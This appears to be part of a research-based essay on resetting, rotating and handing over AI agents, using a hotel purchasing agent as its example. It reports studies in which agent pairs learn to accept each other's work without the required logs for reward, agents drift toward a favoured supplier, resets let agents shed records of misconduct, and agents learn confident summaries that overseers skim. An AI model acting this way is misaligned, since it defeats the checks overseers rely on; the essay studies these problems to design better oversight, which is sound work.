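Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, propose rotation as one of several ways to stop AI agents from colluding. They would periodically change the agents' model versions, their partners and how the system oversees them. They also suggest retraining agents on fresh data and moving them between pools of tasks. Their argument resembles the one for rotating officials, but they did not test it in an experiment.

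Later that year, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested much of the idea in an experiment where pairs of agents repeatedly checked each other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the messages were too short to hold one. Since accepting usually earned a reward, the pairs learned to accept without the log. Once a pair had done so twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. He did this for 15 pairs from each of three models.

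Stopping the reward did not end the habit, even when the agents were told it had stopped. Replacing one agent with a fresh copy didn't work well either. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer always followed the rule, but the remaining agent still accepted unchecked work in more than half of its verdicts. When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept unchecked work too, and building the newcomer on a different model didn't prevent this. In 69 of 90 runs with such newcomers, the joint habit returned within five rounds.

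Deleting both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended the habit in every pair, and so did removing its cause. Once the agents learned that complete logs could be sent, they read the logs and rejected almost all of the faulty work Cahyono had planted.

Rotating partners had so little effect because the remaining agent didn't need its old partner. An agent that was only trading favours should have stopped when the newcomer rejected its work. In two of the three models, the remaining agent accepted work less often than before, so the partner had some influence. But mostly the agents seem to have learned that a summary is good enough evidence, and they applied this to whoever came next. The proposal by Idowu and colleagues fits simpler pricing programs better. These programs learn by trial and error how to respond to one rival, and earlier research found that their collusion breaks down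 when they meet a new one.

This test involved colleagues bending a rule they could not follow, which is quite different from a purchasing agent growing too trusting of a supplier, and it didn't cover rotating overseers. Still, it gives the hotel a reason to look for causes. If its agent skips second quotes because rivals take three days to reply and the laundry needs sheets tomorrow, a reset will remove the habit only until the next urgent order, so ordering earlier would help more.

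Resets can also destroy evidence. Idowu and colleagues warn that an agent can shed its record of past misconduct if it is easy to reset or copy. The hotel therefore needs a log that the agent can't alter and a reset doesn't erase.

### Running the same case twice

Staff can run the colleague test literally only with software, by giving a fresh copy of the agent the same invoices but not the notes. Suppose the two disagree on 12 of 200 invoices, and staff check those 12 against delivery records. If the fresh copy was right about ten of them, the notes are probably making the agent too lenient. If the agent with the notes was right about ten, it has probably learned something useful about Harlow. Staff should also check some invoices on which the two agreed, since both may have relied on the same false document, and run each version more than once to allow for chance.

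A fresh copy may lack facts it needs. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted nine defects in each of 47 software designs. Each design came with a scripted conversation in which a developer had settled the details. One fresh reviewer read only the design, and another, using the same model, also read the conversation.

| Type of defect | Found with the design alone | Found with the conversation too |
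|---|---|---|
| The design leaves out an agreed decision | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| The design contradicts something agreed only in the conversation | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| The design is wrong or inconsistent in itself | 88.4% | 87.5% |

The middle row is extreme because Farrag kept only contradictions that a reader could not detect from the design alone. In one, the developer had asked for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design allowed five minutes. A fresh copy of the agent also can't know that Harlow promised the hotel a 5% discount unless it sees the agreement. The hotel should therefore withhold the agent's notes from the copy but give it the hotel's instructions, the contract and independent price data.

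The last row suggests that reading a history doesn't in itself make a reviewer less alert. But these conversations were short and recorded what the developer wanted, so the result may not hold for a reviewer who has read a year of friendly explanations from someone selling goods.

Starting a fresh session also helps less than one might hope. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), a model reviewed code, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. A review in a fresh session did better than a second review in the session that had produced the work, but not reliably better than a single review in that session. Every method missed more than two thirds of the errors.

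The hotel could use another developer's model for the comparison. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compared self-review, in which a model checks its own answers, with review by a model from a different family. Self-review caught the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers and did not significantly improve accuracy. The outside reviewer caught fewer errors but did improve accuracy significantly. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful correction, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

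If a copy of the same model disagrees with the agent, the likely cause is the notes, because little else differs. A disagreement with another developer's model is harder to trace, because the cause could be the notes or the model, but it may reveal a mistake that every copy of the agent's model would make.

The hotel can also delete part of the agent's memory and rerun a case. Cahyono did this with the pairs that had stopped asking for logs. For GPT-6 Luna, deleting the past chat ended the habit, while deleting the agents' private reflections made little difference. For DeepSeek's model, no single deletion had much effect. So a manager who removes the entry that looks responsible may change nothing, and should rerun the case to check.

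### The people who watch the agents

A person who approves an agent's actions can come to trust the agent too much, as the inspector did with the plant's engineers. After 300 sensible orders, the hotel's manager may approve the next one without reading it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI wears down the attention and skill the job requires. Agents produce more material than anyone can read, and people who must approve one request after another stop looking closely.

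Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include breaks, shifts, and moving people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Working without AI also maintains the skills people need to judge its output. The researchers would separate roles too, so that nobody approves work they benefit from.

The paper also suggests planting known errors in an agent's output. An overseer who misses them could take a break, retrain or move to another task. Unlike ordinary rotation, this singles people out. The planted errors give managers a direct measure of attention, but they also require close monitoring of employees, and the paper warns that employers could use the results to judge performance. The proposals draw on research into automation and human attention. The paper does not test whether rotation keeps the overseers of AI agents alert.

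A new overseer would bring fresh attention and no habit of trusting the agent. But she needs to see some of the invoices, because if she sees only the agent's summaries, she will depend on it for information as much as her predecessor did.

Careless approvals can also affect the agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train on them. Agents would then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and overseers would check even less. Excluding every rating from Harlow would not prevent this, because the approvals come from the hotel. Planted errors could help here too. If a colleague plants an obvious overcharge in an invoice on Monday and the manager approves it, the developer should not train on Monday's other approvals.

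## How often should an agent be reset, and what should its successor inherit?

If the hotel clears its purchasing agent's memory too often, the agent has to keep relearning the suppliers. If it waits too long, any bias toward Harlow costs more each week. A simple model shows how to balance the two, but the model and its numbers are only illustrative because nobody has measured these costs for a real purchasing agent.

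Suppose that knowing the suppliers is worth up to G a week to the hotel. A new agent gains this experience with a time constant of τ weeks, meaning that about 63% of the remaining gap closes every τ weeks. An agent that starts from nothing therefore loses about Gτ in total while it learns. Each handover also costs K in staff time, and the notes let the successor keep a share h of the old agent's experience. One reset then costs

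K + (1 − h)Gτ

Drift costs nothing at first and d more each week, so it averages dT/2 over a term of T weeks. For terms well above τ, the hotel's average weekly loss is

(K + (1 − h)Gτ)/T + dT/2

Longer terms reduce the first part and increase the second. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, at

T = √(2(K + (1 − h)Gτ)/d)

Let G = 20, τ = 4, d = 0.1 and K = 10. If the successor starts with an empty memory (h = 0), the loss from a reset is 90 and the best term is about 42 weeks. With a good handover (K = 2, h = 0.9), the loss falls to 10 and the best term to about 14 weeks, so better notes justify more frequent resets.

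The exact reset date matters less than the quality of the handover. Making the term half or twice its best length raises the weekly loss by 25%, while the better handover cuts it by two thirds, from 4.2 to 1.4.

### When the notes pass on the drift

So far the notes have carried experience but no drift. Now suppose that a share r of each agent's drift passes to its successor. After several resets, every agent starts with a drift of s, where s = r(s + dT), and so s = rdT/(1 − r). Average drift becomes

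dT(1/2 + r/(1 − r))

With the good handover and r = 0.5, average drift is three times as high for the same term, and the best term falls to about 8 weeks.

| Handover | Cost of one reset | Best term | Average weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty memory | 90 | 42 weeks | 4.2 |
| Good notes, no drift passed on | 10 | 14 weeks | 1.4 |
| Good notes, half the drift passed on | 10 | 8 weeks | 2.4 |

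As r nears 1, no reset interval helps, because each successor inherits almost all of the last agent's drift. With these numbers, an empty memory is better than good notes once the notes pass on more than about 80% of the drift. The hotel should therefore work out what to hand over before deciding when to reset the agent.

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) gives a rough idea of r. Models judged whether 32 Taiwanese officials should lose their posts in recall votes. One model read ten social media comments, mostly in favour of recall, and its judgement moved by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to +1. It passed its judgement and reasons to a second model, which passed its own to a third. Neither successor saw the comments, but their judgements moved by 0.105 and 0.078. So about 60% of the shift remained after the first handover, and about 75%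 of that remained after the second.

An r of 0.6 would shorten the hotel's best term to about 7 weeks. But ten comments are very different from a year of emails, and every model in the chain also had the full official evidence. A successor that relies on Harlow for its prices would have less evidence to correct it.

### Does drift keep growing?

The model assumes that drift grows steadily. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off. They measured how far a model's probabilities for its next words diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. In one task, models kept rewriting a passage under fixed rules while a user pushed for a more informal style. In another, they played customers with a fixed goal. Divergence moved up and down but did not keep rising. For the rewriting task, Dongre and colleagues fitted the equation

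change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, divergence tends to return to the level −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the level was 20.4.

Giving the models two reminders of their goal reduced divergence by 6% to 12% in the customer task. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B but slightly raised it for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

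These conversations lasted only about eight to ten turns, so they can't show what happens over months. The fitted equation also doesn't show that drift built up and then stopped. For two of the three models, b was close to −1, as it would be if divergence merely varied at random around a fixed level from the first turn.

Results from longer conversations are mixed. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that over 100 turns, models told to be cold became warmer and those told to be sarcastic became less hostile, so both moved toward the model's default manner. A purchasing agent told to be tough might likewise soften to its default friendliness and then stay there. In conversations of up to 60 turns, *PASK* (2026) found that GPT-5 Mini's score fell from 86.7 to 70.3, while Gemini 3 Flash improved in the early turns. Rath reports drift that speeds up, but only in simulated workflows.

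If drift levels off, the hotel should reset less often or not at all. Suppose drift first grows at 0.1 a week, then flattens toward a ceiling of 2 with a time constant of 20 weeks. Once an agent is near the ceiling, replacing it prevents a loss of at most 2 × 20 = 40 before the successor has drifted as far. A reset to an empty memory loses 90, so it is never worthwhile. A reset with good, drift-free notes loses 10 and is still worthwhile, but the best term lengthens from 14 weeks to about 19.

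If drift reaches its maximum within a few turns, even easy resets achieve little. The hotel would do better to lower that maximum, perhaps by repeating its rules before every order.

### What the successor needs

A successor that starts without notes has to do more work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents at 181 points and had other agents take over. Successors that received notes or the full log typically needed 20% to 59% fewer steps than those that received only the files. They also solved more tasks, but with notes the gain was clear for only one of three models. KC and Budathoki told successors to treat the handover as historical evidence and to check it before relying on it.

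The hotel's new agent needs facts with their sources, such as "Harlow wrote on 3 March that cotton had risen 8%; nobody checked". It also needs a list of open commitments, which are undelivered orders, disputed invoices and any discount Harlow has promised. The hotel should withhold judgements about people, such as "Harlow is reliable", and inferred preferences, such as "the manager likes Harlow". If the old agent recorded that staff checked nine of Harlow's explanations and found eight to be true, the new agent can judge Harlow's reliability for itself.

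Open commitments need particular care. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested handovers that contained a firm restriction. An auditing model found that information about the restriction was lost in 28% of cases when the handover mentioned a deadline first or left an unresolved approval for someone further along, and in none when the restriction was passed on directly. The hotel should therefore copy its rules word for word, especially because repeated summaries also tend to drop them.

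*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) warns that a successor may repeat a finished operation even when the handover correctly says it is done. The new agent should therefore check the order system before it buys anything, so that it doesn't pay for the same linen twice.

### Why facts and attitudes travel together

Removing Harlow's claims from the notes might not remove Harlow's influence. In the Taiwanese experiment, about 5% of the first model's written reasons repeated a claim from the comments, but the other 95% came with a similar shift in judgement. The reasons had become more negative in tone. When the model passed on only its judgement and confidence, the later models' average drift was 0.021, compared with 0.097 when it passed on its reasons too. So passing on only a rating of Harlow might do less harm than including a friendly paragraph that explains the rating.

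A successor can also inherit drift through facts. When newer models took over the simulated investment fund in the longest test by Menon and colleagues, most invested new money correctly but failed to sell the unsuitable shares that the old model had bought. The hotel's new agent could likewise compare prices on every new order but leave an overpriced Harlow contract in place. A list of open commitments should therefore show which ones the hotel can still cancel.

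Some notes are useful for one task and harmful for another. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours. Every hour the software started a new session and restored the island, but the agents kept their notes. The researchers then gave them specific goals and compared them with 13 agents that had no notes. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, against 3.5 for the newcomers. The groups did about equally well at building a tall tower, but two experienced agents did worse than every newcomer.

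One of the weaker builders had wrongly written in its notes that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them. The hourly resets had not removed this belief, but when Cloos and colleagues deleted it from the notes, the agent built taller towers. Another agent had noted a throwing technique that worked. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto the highest point, but it got more objects there, apparently because it returned to a slower, more reliable method.

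Software can screen notes before an agent reuses them. In *DriftGuard* (2026), one model scores each memory for risk and another rewrites the risky ones to remove malicious or unsafe instructions. The note "Harlow helped us out in March" contains no instruction, so such a filter could easily leave it unchanged. Dabas and colleagues found that neither prompt warnings nor relevance filters fully stopped notes about a user's habits from affecting unrelated tasks.

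Gradually forgetting old notes would not solve the problem either. Lam and colleagues suggest archiving memories according to how long ago the agent last retrieved them. But the agent deals with Harlow every week, so it would keep retrieving its notes on Harlow and they would never be archived.

The hotel can instead keep a note but hide it from some decisions. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) separates what an agent stores from what it may use for a particular answer. The hotel's agent could then see its history with Harlow when it chases a late delivery, but not when it compares quotes. The hotel could also reverse a mistake. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends this because deleting too much and keeping too much can both do harm.

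### Tests of selective memory

In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems*, Pedada, Dhavala and Patil (2026) tested a memory that keeps task instructions, descriptions of the data, tool settings and rules for the output. It discards the agent's reasoning, its failed attempts and any changes the user didn't approve. Agents had to produce a report in a format that the user had specified only in an earlier session. They succeeded in all 12 trials with selective memory, 8 of 12 with the full history and none without memory. The difference between 12 and 8 could be due to chance, but selective memory needed half as much input as the full history. The test shows that selective notes can preserve experience with less input, but it doesn't show that they prevent drift, because it involved no supplier or other counterpart.

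How much to pass on also depends on the successor. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through coding tasks. The successor always received the edited files, but only sometimes the record of how its predecessor had worked. The table shows how much of the gap between the two models' success rates each combination recovered.

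| Switch | Claude, with the record | Claude, files only | GPT, with the record | GPT, files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model to stronger | 47% | 64% | 36% | 84% |
| Stronger model to weaker | 50% | 28% | 79% | 53% |

Successors needed their predecessor's record when the predecessor was a stronger model, but did better without it when the predecessor was weaker. If the same holds for purchasing, a hotel that upgrades its agent should give the new one the orders and contracts but little of the old agent's reasoning.

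### Resets in use

Some developers already reset agents regularly. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how hundreds of agents at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in about a week. Each cycle of work began with a fresh start, which Lin says the system still needs "to combat drift and tunnel vision". The post doesn't compare the results with a run without resets.

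The need for resets can disappear when the model changes. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as its context window filled up. Summarising the session did not fix this, so the software cleared the context and gave a new agent a handover file. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" for that model. These resets addressed a fault in long coding sessions rather than a bias in anyone's favour, but the hotel should also recheck its reset interval whenever it changes models.

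Resetting an agent when it has measurably drifted would be better still. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose a measure that needs only the messages, but they haven't yet tested whether it can detect drift in time.

The hotel could start by comparing the agent with a fresh copy every month, using invoices that staff have checked independently. If the agent misses more and more overcharges that the fresh copy catches, the hotel can estimate d from the trend. If the gap stops growing, drift has levelled off. After a reset, the hotel can run the same comparison on the successor before it handles any new orders. If the old agent missed ten more overcharges than the fresh copy and the successor misses six more on the same invoices, r is about 0.6, and the hotel should edit the notes before shortening the term.
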